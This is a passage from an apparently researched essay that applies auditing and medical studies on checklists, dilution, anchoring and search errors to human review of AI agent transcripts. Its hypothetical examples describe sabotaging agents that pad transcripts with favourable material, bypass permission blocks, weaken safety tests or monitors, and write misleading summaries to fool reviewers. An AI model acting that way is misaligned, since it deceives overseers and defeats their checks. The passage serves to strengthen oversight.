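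A reviewer could read a blank box on a checklist as either an irrelevant clue or a message that there is nothing new. The result also suggests that dilution can raise suspicion as well as lower it. A reviewer whose estimate of the chance of sabotage returned to 50% would become less suspicious of a transcript with strong evidence of sabotage but far more suspicious of an apparently honest one.

### Dilution among auditors without a checklist

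In 1992, Hackenbrack provided the first evidence of dilution in auditors. Auditors judged how much a company's exposure to fraudulent reporting had changed, and their judgments were less extreme when the evidence included uninformative details. When the relevant evidence pointed to rising risk, favourable and unfavourable details moderated their judgments more than neutral ones did, but the kind of detail made no difference when the evidence pointed to falling risk.

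Later researchers asked when dilution goes away. Hoffman and Patton found in 1997 that it occurred whether or not auditors were held accountable for their judgments. Glover also found that year that accountability made no difference, but that time pressure reduced dilution without removing it. But in 2006, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus reported that accountability affected how often dilution occurred and how strong it was.

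In 1999, Shelton compared how auditors of different ranks judged whether a company could stay in business. Irrelevant details weakened the judgments of senior auditors, who rank below managers, but not those of experienced managers and partners. Experience may protect auditors less when they look for fraud, because they get fewer chances to learn about fraud than about business failure.

Irrelevant information can also push suspicion up. *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* varied how likeable the client was. Auditors thought fraud was less likely when they liked the client and more likely when they didn't. Those with little experience assessing fraud let their feelings about the client affect how they interpreted evidence about the managers. Having to explain their judgments helped only the auditors who had that experience.

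Eilifsen and colleagues ran two experiments, and only one showed strong dilution. In the first, participants read about a company with three signs of fraud and estimated the chance of fraud. They estimated it again after learning three more facts, which experienced audit managers had mostly rated as uninformative. When these facts were favourable to the company, the average estimate fell by 25 percentage points if participants answered with a probability and by 8 if they worked with frequencies (how many companies out of a group).

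In the second experiment, Eilifsen and colleagues used irrelevant facts from Hoffman and Patton's study, and no group's average estimate changed by more than about 2 points. The facts in the first experiment were less clearly irrelevant, and the expert panel had disagreed about some of them. Participants in the second experiment were also more experienced. Its practising auditors averaged 8.4 years in the profession, compared with 2.6 in the first, but experience did not predict the results within either experiment.

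The order of the evidence may matter too. Eilifsen and colleagues presented the relevant facts first, so participants had already made one estimate before they saw the irrelevant ones. LaBella and Koehler used a similar order in a 2004 psychology experiment with urns and found that people largely ignored neutral evidence. In a real audit file or an agent transcript, relevant and irrelevant facts are mixed together.

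Calling these details irrelevant is also a problem because 87 of the 110 participants in the second experiment rated at least one of the three as relevant to fraud. If someone believes that a fact is evidence of honesty, lowering the estimate is consistent with that belief. The mistake would be the belief itself, which a better list or better training might correct.

### Wood's test of the checklist

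The auditors in these studies worked without a checklist. Wood tested whether a checklist makes dilution worse, using 140 senior auditors from the largest accounting firms, with an average of 38 months' experience. They rated the likelihood of fraud at an imaginary textbook publisher, Wordsworth Press, from 0 (much less likely than normal) to 9 (much more likely than normal).

The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, which means that it varied three things and assigned each auditor to one of the eight combinations:

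- **Checklist.** Half the groups received a list of 19 fraud risk factors from SAS 99 before reading the case and marked each one yes or no. The others had no list.
- **Level of risk.** In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on fairly aggressive sales goals and four of the seven board seats belonged to the chief executive's family. In the low-risk version, managers received salaries and six of the seven directors came from outside the company.
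- **Irrelevant details.** Half the groups read only relevant evidence. The others also read six details scattered through the case, for example that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays or was looking for ways to recycle by-products.

Wood had chosen the details by asking nine partners and managers how much each one would affect their view of fraud risk. On average, 80% of them rated a given detail zero. The auditors in the main experiment also rated the details close to zero.

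Dilution here means the average rating without the irrelevant details minus the average with them. A positive figure shows that the details lowered suspicion.

| Risk | Checklist | Relevant evidence only | With irrelevant details | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 5.58 | 4.82 | 0.76 |
| Low | No | 5.61 | 5.37 | 0.24 |
| High | Yes | 7.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| High | No | 6.07 | 6.60 | −0.53 |

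Averaged over the two levels of risk, dilution was 0.63 with the checklist and −0.15 without it. If the checklist had no real effect, the chance of a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would be 4% (one-tailed p = .040), which is statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold. A two-tailed test, which also counts differences in the opposite direction, would give a p of about .08 and miss that threshold.

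The individual comparisons are weaker still. Among checklist users, the fall in ratings was not significant at either risk level alone (one-tailed p = .071 and .064). The gap between users and non-users was significant only at high risk, and about half of it came from non-users becoming more suspicious after reading irrelevant details. That rise in suspicion was not significant either, and no theory of dilution predicts it.

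Two of Wood's three predictions failed. One was that auditors without a checklist would show dilution, as in the earlier studies, but they didn't. The other was that checklist users would show more dilution at high risk than at low risk, but they showed slightly less.

The ratings themselves are also more favourable to the checklist than the dilution figures. When the high-risk case contained only relevant evidence, the checklist raised suspicion, with users giving an average rating of 7.00 and non-users 6.07. A standard t-test on the published averages gives a two-tailed p of about .025. Adding irrelevant details removed that advantage but left the users' average (6.50) practically the same as the non-users' (6.60).

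Irrelevant details also did not make checklist users in Wood's data worse at telling the two versions of the company apart. With only relevant evidence, their ratings of the high-risk version were 1.42 points above those of the low-risk one, compared with 0.46 for non-users. With irrelevant details, the gap was 1.68 for users and 1.23 for non-users. The groups were small enough for these differences to be chance, but they run opposite to Pincus's result. The irrelevant details seem to have made checklist users less suspicious of both versions.

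The design may have favoured the checklist. Wood created the high-risk version by changing pay and control of the board, and the list had items about both. A real fraud might not match the list so well.

### One tick in ten

Wood varied the irrelevant details in the case but gave every checklist user the same list. A long list may cause a related problem by itself, because most of its boxes will usually be blank. No experiment described here tested this directly, but the arithmetic shows why blank boxes could mislead a reviewer.

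Suppose a checklist has one strong sign and nine weak ones. The strong sign appears in 40% of sabotaged transcripts and 4% of honest ones, a ratio of 10. Each weak sign appears in 10% of sabotaged transcripts and 8% of honest ones, a ratio of 1.25. A reviewer finds the strong sign and none of the others.

The absence of a weak sign has a ratio of 90% ÷ 92%, or about 0.98. If the signs occur independently, the nine blanks together have a ratio of (90% ÷ 92%)⁹, or about 0.82. The combined ratio is 10 × 0.82, or 8.2. The blanks are a little reassuring, but the odds of sabotage still rise about eightfold.

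The reviewer sees one tick and nine blanks. Someone judging by the overall impression, or by how closely the transcript matched the list, would probably find that reassuring. For a base rate of 1%, the table shows how badly the number of ticks can mislead. These percentages are also invented.

| Signs present | Boxes ticked | Change in the odds | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sign only | 1 of 10 | × 8.2 | 7.7% |
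| One weak sign only | 1 of 10 | × 0.66 | 0.7% |
| Five weak signs | 5 of 10 | × 1.7 | 1.7% |
| All nine weak signs, but not the strong one | 9 of 10 | × 4.7 | 4.5% |

Two transcripts with one tick each differ more than tenfold in their probability of sabotage, and a transcript with nine weak signs is less suspicious than one with only the strong sign. The difference would probably be greater in practice, because weak signs often occur together, so nine of them would carry less information than is assumed in the table.

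A blank box for a weak sign should barely change the reviewer's conclusion, because the weak signs are almost as common in honest transcripts as in sabotaged ones. Removing the weak signs from the list would therefore lose very little information, and it would leave the reviewer with a single box, where a tick would be hard to overlook.

### From lower ratings to the claim that checklists hurt

The case against red-flag checklists depends on several premises, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

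One premise is that checklist users give lower ratings when fraud is present. Pincus found this, as did Asare and Wright. Wood did not find it for the high-risk company, but that company was described only as risky, not as fraudulent. *Reliance on Decision Aids* (1997), an experiment by Eining and colleagues, compared a checklist with two computerised aids and no aid. Auditors using a statistical model distinguished levels of fraud risk better than checklist users and unaided auditors, and those using an expert system did better still. The published summary reports no harm from the checklist compared with no aid.

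In *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment*, Alon and Dwyer (2010) found that groups using an aid with fraud risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on it less. Discussion may prevent some of the mistakes people make when they use a list alone. Most companies have not said whether their transcript reviewers work alone or in groups.

A lower rating is not necessarily a worse one, though the critics also assume it is. Even when the company is fraudulent, the right level of suspicion depends on the auditor's evidence and the base rate. In the first experiment by Eilifsen and colleagues, the base rate of fraud was 1%, and the benchmark answer from Bayes' rule was about 8%. Participants who answered with probabilities were off by an average of 54 percentage points, so most must have guessed far too high. The benchmark left out the three signs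 of fraud in the case, so the correct answer was probably above 8%. Even so, dilution may have moved many of these participants closer to it.

Higher ratings can also be uninformative if they rise for honest and fraudulent companies alike. Hayes describes a 1997 study in which Zimbelman required some auditors to assess fraud risk separately from other audit risks. They spent longer reading the red flags and planned more hours of work in both the fraudulent and the honest case. Pincus's experiment is the best evidence that a checklist can harm judgment, because ratings fell for the fraudulent company but did not change significantly for the honest one.

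It is unclear whether dilution caused the lower ratings. Wood's experiment is the only one described here that varied both the checklist and the irrelevant details, and its support for dilution is marginal. Two other explanations don't require irrelevant details. The questionnaire may have made auditors consider more good news, as Pincus suggested. The list may also have given its users a low starting value, as anchoring would predict.

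None of these experiments followed an audit to see whether lower ratings led auditors to miss fraud. Participants read short cases (Wood's took about 25 minutes) and gave a rating or wrote a plan. Asare and Wright found that suspicion made auditors keener to consult a specialist, which is the best reason to think that lower ratings matter. But they also found that suspicion did not improve the procedures auditors planned, which suggests that the effect may be limited.

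Finally, the lists tested in these experiments may have been poor ones. Wood's questionnaire was generic, and some items had nothing to do with the client. According to Eilifsen and colleagues, Bell and Carcello found in 2000 that several factors in the auditing standards did not predict fraud well, including high management turnover and pay based on recorded performance. Wood's list had an item on turnover, and performance-based pay was one of the two features that made the textbook publisher "high-risk". A checklist of signs with known likelihood ratios might produce different results. Boritz and Timoshenko have defended checklists against this line of research.

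Studies that compare checklists with something else cannot show that checklists do harm. Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues (2022), in *Fraud Risk Assessment*, summarise two experiments, first published in 2018, that compared a checklist with a one-page story based on a real enforcement case. Novices who read stories organised their knowledge of fraud more like experts, and auditors who read stories made more expert-like judgments than checklist users. The stories may have helped while the checklist made no difference. Stories also give readers a picture of a typical fraud, so such a picture alone probably doesn't spoil judgment. Stories may help because they show how the signs fit together, which a list of separate items does not.

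Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that a generic checklist can lower auditors' suspicion in some fraud cases. They provide much weaker evidence that dilution is the reason, and they don't show that checklists make auditors worse in general.

### Dilution in agent transcripts

Transcript reviewers see far more irrelevant material than Wood's auditors did. Wood added six details to a short case, whereas a typical HackBench transcript has one hacking command among hundreds of legitimate ones. If irrelevant details weaken strong evidence, they could weaken it more in a long transcript.

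Much of this material will also look favourable. A sabotaging agent that also completes its ordinary task, as in SHADE-Arena, may write clear code, run the tests and report most results accurately. If sabotaging agents do these things about as often as honest ones, a reviewer should ignore these behaviours. But a reviewer who compares the transcript with a picture of a typical saboteur may count each one as evidence of innocence. An agent trying to deceive its reviewers could add such material without writing anything false.

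An agent's manner could have a similar effect. If auditors judge likeable clients more leniently, reviewers may do the same with a polite, apologetic agent, although no one appears to have tested this. Experience might protect them, as it protected Shelton's managers and partners, but confirmed sabotage is so rare that even experienced reviewers may have seen very few cases.

Wood recommended that firms separate collecting the evidence from judging it. A senior auditor could fill in the checklist, and then either a more experienced manager could assess the risk or a formula could calculate the risk from the answers. The first arrangement would suit a company where one person searches the transcript and another decides whether to escalate. It would help only if the second person saw the evidence behind each tick, because someone who saw only one tick and nine blanks could make the same mistake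 as the person who filled in the form.

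## How a list or a score anchors the reviewer

Anchoring may also help explain why some checklist users gave low fraud ratings. Anchoring means staying too close to a starting value or first impression when forming a judgment. An auditor who starts with a long questionnaire and gives mostly reassuring answers may settle on a low estimate of fraud, then not raise it enough after reading the rest of the file. Unlike dilution, anchoring can distort a judgment even when every detail is relevant.

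Starting from a first estimate is often sensible. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, give the example of someone who inherits an antique chair and values it by starting from a dealer's price for a similar one in slightly better condition. But the owner would overvalue the chair if they started from the price of one worth thousands more because its designer signed it, and didn't subtract enough for the missing signature.

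### Changing only the starting value

Researchers separate bias from sensible use of a starting value by changing only that value. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number the wheel landed on. People who got higher numbers then gave higher estimates of the percentage. The number was random and unrelated to the United Nations, so any effect it had on the estimates was bias.

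An AI monitor's score does carry information, so it needs a different test, which changes the order of the evidence. Under Bayes' rule,

final odds = base-rate odds × ratio for the score × ratio for what the transcript adds

The product is the same in either order, so reviewers who see the score first should reach the same probability, on average, as reviewers who see it last. If those who see it first give answers closer to the score, they are anchoring on it.

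Anchoring is hard to prevent. In the research that Chapman and Johnson review, people asked when Einstein first visited the United States anchored as strongly on the year 1215 as on plausible dates. In another study, most participants denied that the anchor had influenced them, although it had. Warning people did not help. Rewards for accuracy failed to reduce anchoring in three of four attempts and had a marginal effect in the other.

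Anchoring may explain the lower ratings, but none of the checklist experiments on auditors tested this directly by changing only the starting value.

### Anchors in auditing and medicine

In a classic study, *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, Joyce and Biddle (1981) asked some auditors whether significant executive fraud occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies audited by the largest accounting firms. They asked others the same question with 200 in place of 10. Each auditor then estimated the true number. According to Collins, in *Heuristics in corporate decision making*, the first group's estimates were about a third of the second group's. Bazerman, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, describes using a version of the question in class. Students given the low number produce estimates about half as large as those given the high number, and most students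 say the number made no difference to them.

The auditors were estimating a base rate, and an error in the base rate affects the estimate for every case. For a sign with a likelihood ratio of 10, starting from a base rate of 3% instead of 1% raises the final probability of fraud from about 9% to about 24%.

Some auditors may have taken the number as a hint, since people expect a speaker to mention only what matters. Other experiments that Chapman and Johnson describe avoided this problem by using obviously arbitrary numbers, such as digits from participants' phone numbers. The fraud question gave auditors no sign that its number was arbitrary, so part of the shift could have been a sensible response to what looked like information.

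In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (2007), Brewer, Chapman and colleagues tested whether an anchor also changes what professionals do. They mailed a survey to 461 family doctors in Iowa, and 191 completed it. The survey described a patient who might have a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in the lung. It asked some doctors whether the chance of an embolism was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90%. It then asked for their own estimate and a treatment plan. The average estimate was 23% after the low number and 53% after the high one, a difference of about a third of the distance between the anchors.

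The treatment plans did not differ, which is surprising because doctors who gave higher estimates tended to choose more aggressive treatment. An earlier experiment with HIV-positive patients had also found that anchors changed estimates of risk but not choices of treatment. Telling some doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers did not reduce anchoring.

Brewer and colleagues discuss several explanations without settling on one. The treatment scale may be part of the reason. It had three levels (wait, test, or treat), and almost two-thirds of the doctors chose a test as their most aggressive step. For a potentially fatal condition, estimates of 23% and 53% are probably both high enough to justify testing.

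The effect of an anchor on transcript review may therefore depend on how the company turns judgments into decisions. A reviewer who would escalate anything above 5% will escalate whether they rate a transcript at 23% or 53%. But if the company escalates only transcripts that reviewers rate above 50%, an anchor that moves the rating by 30 points could determine whether a transcript is escalated.

Prior ratings don't always influence auditors. *Establishing a baseline for assessing the frequency of auditors' comments concerning perceived client integrity* reports an experiment with 494 managers and senior auditors from five of the six largest firms at the time. The experiment varied the client's integrity in a fraud case, but the auditors were insensitive to the integrity rating when they assessed risk and planned their work. This is evidence against a general tendency to follow whatever rating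 comes first. The result is only partly reassuring, because a client's integrity is relevant to fraud and the auditors should have taken some notice of it.

Reviewers who are shown no numbers will still have a starting point. In Butler's experiments on how auditors assess risk when they test a sample of records, experienced auditors seemed to start from an internal anchor of 5% to 10%, rather than from even odds or a figure in the problem. If only one in 10,000 of the transcripts under review contained sabotage, a reviewer who started from 5% would start 500 times too high. Telling reviewers the base rate, where the company can estimate it, would give them a better starting point.

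Training may help, but the evidence conflicts. In *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021) found anchoring among 85 Swiss auditors, but less among those who knew about such biases. Those auditors probably differed from their colleagues in other ways, so the knowledge itself may not have protected them. The experiments that randomly assigned people to a warning are better evidence, and the warnings failed in those experiments.

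### The list as a set of explanations

A list with no numbers on it can also influence a reviewer by suggesting what might have happened. In 1997 Anderson and colleagues studied auditors trying to explain an unusual change in a company's financial ratios. Such a change can have an ordinary business cause or come from an error in the accounts. Auditors who concentrated on a list of possible causes that were mostly errors raised their estimate of the probability that an error was the cause.

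In *Comment on 'The Effects of Interference and Availability'* (1997), a fellow researcher praised the theory behind the experiment but objected to two parts of its method. One was how much information the auditors received. A list supplied by a researcher will have more influence on people who know little else about the company. The other was that the auditors had to reassess the probability of error. Asking for the same estimate again can suggest that the first answer should change, so the second request may have caused some of the rise.

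In this experiment the list made auditors more suspicious, whereas the red-flag checklists that Pincus and later Asare and Wright tested had made them less suspicious. Auditors use a list of possible errors to explain something odd they have already found, but with a red-flag checklist they look for each sign and usually don't find it.

*The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments* describes a more direct test of a list's contents. Eighty-nine auditors assessed the risk of fraud using one of two aids. One covered the three standard categories of incentive, opportunity and attitude, and the other added capability, meaning the skills and personal traits needed to exploit an opportunity for fraud. Auditors with the four-part aid rated the risk significantly higher, but that may mean only that they had become more suspicious of every chief executive.

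The explanations a checklist omits may influence a reviewer as much as the ones it includes. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that auditors who focus on the risk of honest error can overlook the risk of fraud. A transcript checklist could cause the same problem. If the only causes it lists for a forbidden action are a misread instruction, a tool failure and excessive persistence, a reviewer will probably find one that fits. A reviewer whose checklist lists only sabotage and scheming may accuse an agent that made a mistake. A form could at least present both possibilities by asking for the best innocent explanation, the best guilty one, and then evidence that would distinguish them.

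### Rating the parts before the whole

A favourable first impression can act as an anchor too. Regulators and practitioners worried that auditors who thought well of a client's managers would pay too little attention to strong incentives or easy opportunities for fraud. One proposed remedy is to split the judgment into parts, so that the impression of the managers affects only one part.

Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*, tested how much 52 audit managers' overall ratings of fraud risk responded to evidence about opportunity and incentive when the attitude of the client's managers suggested low risk. Some of the auditors rated attitude, opportunity and incentive separately before rating overall fraud risk. The others gave only the overall rating.

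The separate ratings made auditors more sensitive to evidence about incentive and opportunity, but apparently only when it suggested a low risk of fraud. When it suggested a high risk, both groups responded equally. The ratings therefore seem to have helped auditors clear low-risk companies, but they gave no extra help in recognising high-risk ones, which was the original concern.

Separate ratings would still be useful to a company with many false alarms, because reviewers who can clear honest transcripts more confidently have more time for the rest. But they might not help the company catch more sabotage.

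Later studies also support rating the parts separately. *Different Approaches to Fraud Risk Assessment and Their Implications on Audit Planning* found that auditors who did this distinguished high from low fraud risk more sharply than auditors using the traditional method. *Effects of Decomposition and Categorization on Fraud-Risk Assessments* compared separate ratings with sorting the evidence into categories. When the managers' attitude looked good, auditors who rated the parts responded more to changes in incentive and opportunity than those who sorted the evidence. They also saw more need to revise the audit plan and extend their testing. Putting headings on a checklist is therefore unlikely to help as much as asking for a rating under each one.

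The choice of parts to rate matters. Auditing standards also recommend rating how likely a risk is separately from how much damage it would do. *How Fraud Risk Decomposition Affects Auditors' Fraud Risk Assessments* (Simon, Smith and Zimbelman, 2020) summarises several experiments on this split, first published in 2018. Experienced auditors who rated the two separately were less concerned about high-risk fraud schemes than auditors who judged the risk as a whole. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments outside auditing.

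Anchoring is one possible reason, though these experiments don't establish it. Most serious frauds are unlikely in any given company, so an auditor who rates likelihood first starts with a low rating. Thinking about the damage afterwards may not raise the auditor's concern enough.

A form for transcript reviewers could easily contain the same split, with one box for the probability of sabotage and another for its severity. If an agent may have disabled a safety monitor, a reviewer who marks sabotage as unlikely and the damage as severe may end up less worried than one who asks directly whether the case needs an expert. Questions about different pieces of evidence are closer to the split that Wilks and Zimbelman tested. For example, a reviewer could rate separately whether the agent knew about the limit it broke, whose goal the action served, and whether its report to the user was true.

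### Seeing the monitor's verdict first

A reviewer of AI agents usually sees a transcript because a monitor flagged it, and the transcript may come with a score, a summary and a highlighted passage. Each can anchor the reviewer in a different way. Chapman and Johnson describe three stages at which anchoring might occur: finding information, weighing it, and expressing the result on a scale. A highlighted passage mainly affects what the reviewer looks for, a summary affects how they interpret what they find, and a score affects the number they write down.

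Scores are a particular concern because anchors work best when they are on the same scale as the answer. Chapman and Johnson describe a study in which researchers asked some Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes, and asked others whether they would pay $200. Residents then estimated the average contribution at $14 after the low figure and $36 after the high one. When the second question asked what percentage of residents would pay $100, the answers were 24% and 29%, and the researchers found no anchoring effect. Showing a monitor's score of 85 out of 100 beside a box for the reviewer's own probability creates nearly ideal conditions for anchoring.

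A monitor's score may not be a probability. Suppose a monitor scores 80% of sabotaged transcripts and 0.1% of honest ones above 90, a likelihood ratio of 800. If one transcript in 100,000 contains sabotage, a transcript that scores above 90 has only about a 0.8% chance of containing it. A reviewer who started from 90% and adjusted down to 60% would still be far too suspicious.

The agent under review can also anchor the reviewer. McGraw Hill's *Professional Judgement*, a training text based on material from the accounting firm KPMG, warns auditors against anchoring on the figure managers put in the accounts. The closest equivalent in a transcript is the agent's final summary. A reviewer who reads "all tests passed" there before reading the test results starts from the claim of the agent they are checking.

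A wrong AI verdict can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and the most experienced 46%. Some trust was reasonable because most of the suggestions were correct, but even the most experienced radiologists followed bad advice that they could often have caught alone.

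More recent work suggests that showing people what the AI found, without what it concluded, helps. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked facts in AI-written answers with an AI assistant's help. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its label, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and the evidence it had gathered. The benefit may be smaller for transcripts, because checking a fact is easier than judging an agent's motive and the evidence for a fact usually comes from outside the text.

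Evidence can also mislead if the monitor selects it. A reviewer who sees only the three most suspicious commands out of several hundred doesn't know how the agent behaved the rest of the time. Even without a score, this selection could push the reviewer towards judging the agent guilty.

### Using a good score without anchoring on it

A strong objection is that a good monitor's score is information, and a reviewer who ignores it will do worse. In the SHADE-Arena study, all three AI models did better than the human reviewers on the same transcripts. If the monitor is usually right, a sensible reviewer should move towards its score, and one who moves only a little may be anchoring on their own first guess.

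How much the score helps depends on whether the reviewer can tell when it is wrong. Mullin and Cohen (2013) analysed decision aids in general and found that a person who cannot tell when the advice is wrong does better by always accepting it or always ignoring it than by deciding each time whether to accept it.

Suppose a monitor gives the correct verdict on 80% of transcripts, a reviewer working alone is correct on 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 transcripts, both are correct on 480, only the monitor is correct on 320, and only the reviewer is correct on 120. The final accuracy depends on how the reviewer resolves the 440 disagreements.

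| What the reviewer does when they disagree | Correct verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own verdict | 600 |
| Follows the monitor half the time, at random | 700 |
| Always follows the monitor | 800 |
| Overrules the monitor in half of the cases where it is wrong and a tenth of those where it is right | 828 |

To beat the monitor alone, this reviewer must overrule it at a rate more than about 2.7 times as high when it is wrong as when it is right (320 ÷ 120). Reviewers can do that only if they notice things the monitor missed, and they are less likely to notice them if its verdict has already shaped how they read the transcript.

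Reviewers can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the monitor raised its score because the agent's summary left out a failed test. The reviewer sees the high score, then finds the omission and treats it as independent confirmation. If the base rate of sabotage is 1% and the omission has a likelihood ratio of 10, counting the omission once gives a 9% probability of sabotage, and counting it twice gives about 50%. A score is easier to use correctly if the reviewer knows what it was based on.

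A sensible procedure would show the reviewer the evidence before the monitor's verdict. The reviewer first reads the task, the agent's actions and the results, and then the agent's summary or reasoning. In a long transcript, the monitor can mark passages to check, preferably including some ordinary ones so that the reviewer doesn't assume every marked passage is suspicious. The reviewer then records a probability of sabotage and whether they would escalate the case, and only afterward sees the monitor's score, its reasons and how often past transcripts with similar scores turned out to contain sabotage.

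The reviewer can then give a second answer, and the company should keep both. The first answer will also act as an anchor, so some reviewers will move too little towards an accurate score. The company can measure this by comparing the two answers, and could also combine the first answer with the score using a fixed formula. If the reviewer and the monitor still disagree, a second reviewer can read the case without knowing what either concluded. The KPMG-based text similarly advises auditors to ask colleagues to gather and evaluate evidence without revealing their own preferred answer.

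This order takes longer because reviewers have to read more before they get help. The extra time is probably manageable at about 50 transcripts a week, the number Anthropic's reviewers see from its most-used internal platform. It may not be during a large incident, and a company might then show reviewers the score first for most cases and last for a random sample. Comparing the two groups would show how much seeing the score first changed the verdicts.

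## How a finished list ends the search

Dilution and anchoring distort how a reviewer weighs evidence. A checklist may also affect how much evidence a reviewer looks for and how critically they read it. A stopping rule is how a person decides they have looked at enough evidence. Vigilance is sustained attention to rare or unexpected signs.

Reviewers may stop searching because they have filled in every box, or they may keep reading but less critically because the completed form makes the job feel finished. They may also have read so many honest transcripts that they no longer expect a dishonest one, which can happen with or without a checklist. These problems need different remedies, since telling reviewers to read to the end won't help those who already do but expect to find nothing.

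### How auditors decide they have seen enough

White and Harding, in *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe three kinds of stopping rule. With a threshold rule, an auditor stops after collecting a set amount of evidence, or when new evidence no longer adds much. With a mental list, they stop once they have every item they think they need. With a mental model, they build a picture of the client, compare it with what they know about businesses in general, and keep searching until nothing in the picture seems inconsistent. The drawback of a mental list is that it ignores anything peculiar to the case.

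The researchers gave 20 auditors in Sydney a folder of 89 documents about a wine producer and asked them to identify the most significant risks for an audit. The auditors could choose what to read and when to stop. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers classified each step of their reasoning by the stopping rule it fitted.

Every auditor used a mental model to some extent. On average, mental models accounted for 75% of their reasoning and mental lists for about 10%. The auditors read roughly half of the documents and found an average of 3.1 of the seven significant risks. Those who relied more on a mental model tended to find more risks (correlation of 0.45, p = .048).

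That result is fragile. When White and Harding split the auditors at the median, the group that relied more on mental models found slightly fewer risks on average (2.78 against 3.36), a difference that could easily be chance. With only 20 auditors, the correlation may depend on a few of them, such as the manager who relied on a mental model for 95% of the reasoning and found six risks.

The more often an auditor's reasoning fitted a mental list, the fewer documents the auditor tended to open (a correlation of −0.50, p = .026). This is the closest the study comes to showing that a list ends a search early. But nobody had assigned these lists, so auditors who wanted to finish quickly may have preferred to work that way.

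Nine of the auditors also received a printed checklist of 20 items, which they were free to ignore. Five ignored it, one looked at it and put it aside, and three went through it at the end to make sure they had not forgotten anything. The auditors who received the checklist read about as many documents and found about as many risks as the others. Because so few auditors used it, the study cannot show whether a checklist makes people stop early.

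White and Harding point out that nobody held these auditors accountable for their answers. At work, a completed checklist may be easier to defend than a personal judgment that they have searched enough. White and Harding cite a 1997 experiment by Glover, Prawitt and Spilker in which people relied too heavily on a checklist even when they knew it was inaccurate. A transcript reviewer whose manager checks that every form is complete would have a similar reason to stop after filling in the last box.

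### What radiologists miss

Radiologists call a related problem "satisfaction of search", in which someone who finds one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss a second. From 1990 onward, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues tested this by adding artificial nodules to chest X-rays that already showed another abnormality. Radiologists then detected fewer of the original abnormalities.

In later studies, radiologists often kept searching after the first find and sometimes looked directly at the abnormality they missed. Many researchers now prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses" to "satisfaction of search", which implies that people stop looking once they have found something.

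If the same thing happens with transcripts, a reviewer who notices that an agent worked around a permission block could miss that it weakened a safety test 200 steps later. A checklist might make this worse if one tick is enough to escalate the transcript, because the reviewer then has little reason to keep reading. The transcript would still reach an expert, but the expert might investigate only the ticked item.

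People can also miss something in plain view because they are searching for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in CT scans. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the final case. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

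A gorilla has no medical meaning, so the radiologists had not failed at their task. The result still suggests a risk for anyone who searches transcripts for listed signs. A reviewer could read a command used in an unlisted kind of sabotage without noticing anything wrong.

### A complete form and a more lenient auditor

Auditors use a disclosure checklist to confirm that a company's accounts contain the information accounting rules require. The list does not show whether the company's accounting methods are reasonable. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) tested whether the checklist still affects auditors' views of those methods.

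The participants were 55 auditors from one large firm in the Netherlands. Each judged two cases of aggressive accounting, which pushes the rules to their limits. In one, managers who had already missed their bonus target recorded a large loss on a patent, which would make later profits look better. In the other, a company struggling to meet the terms of a bank loan recorded profit early for a construction contract, although costs had run over and a court had allowed a claim against it.

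About half the auditors first filled in a disclosure checklist for each case, with 14 items for the patent and 11 for the contract. The accounts disclosed everything relevant, so the correct answers were reassuring but had no bearing on whether the accounting methods were acceptable. The researchers also told some auditors that the company's managers had hired them, and others that an independent audit committee had. Every auditor rated the accounting from 0 (fully unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable).

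| Who hired the auditor | Case | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Patent | 3.77 | 6.93 |
| Managers | Contract | 3.69 | 6.57 |
| Audit committee | Patent | 4.67 | 5.46 |
| Audit committee | Contract | 4.67 | 4.92 |

In a March 2013 draft of the study, the checklist raised average ratings by about three points among auditors hired by managers and by less than one point among those hired by the committee. The two effects differed significantly in both cases (p = .023 and .019), but each group had only 13 to 15 auditors. The published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors’ Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2018), attributes the result to "a less critical state of mind".

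Auditors who had just confirmed full disclosure were more lenient, and the effect was much larger for those who answered to managers. The researchers think a completed checklist gives auditors a justification for the conclusion their client would like. Full disclosure could also be a sign of good faith that justifies leniency, but that wouldn't explain the difference, because the sign would be equally good whoever had hired the auditors. Since the cases had no single correct answer, the experiment shows that auditors became more lenient but not that they made errors.

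Other results make the auditors' thinking harder to explain. Those who marked more items as missing were no stricter than those who marked fewer, so a clean result doesn't seem to be what reassured them. All four groups also gave similar answers when asked how critically they had looked at the accounts. Auditors could have been less critical without noticing, but the researchers did not measure this directly. They also suggest dilution as an explanation, since the checklist items were irrelevant to the question.

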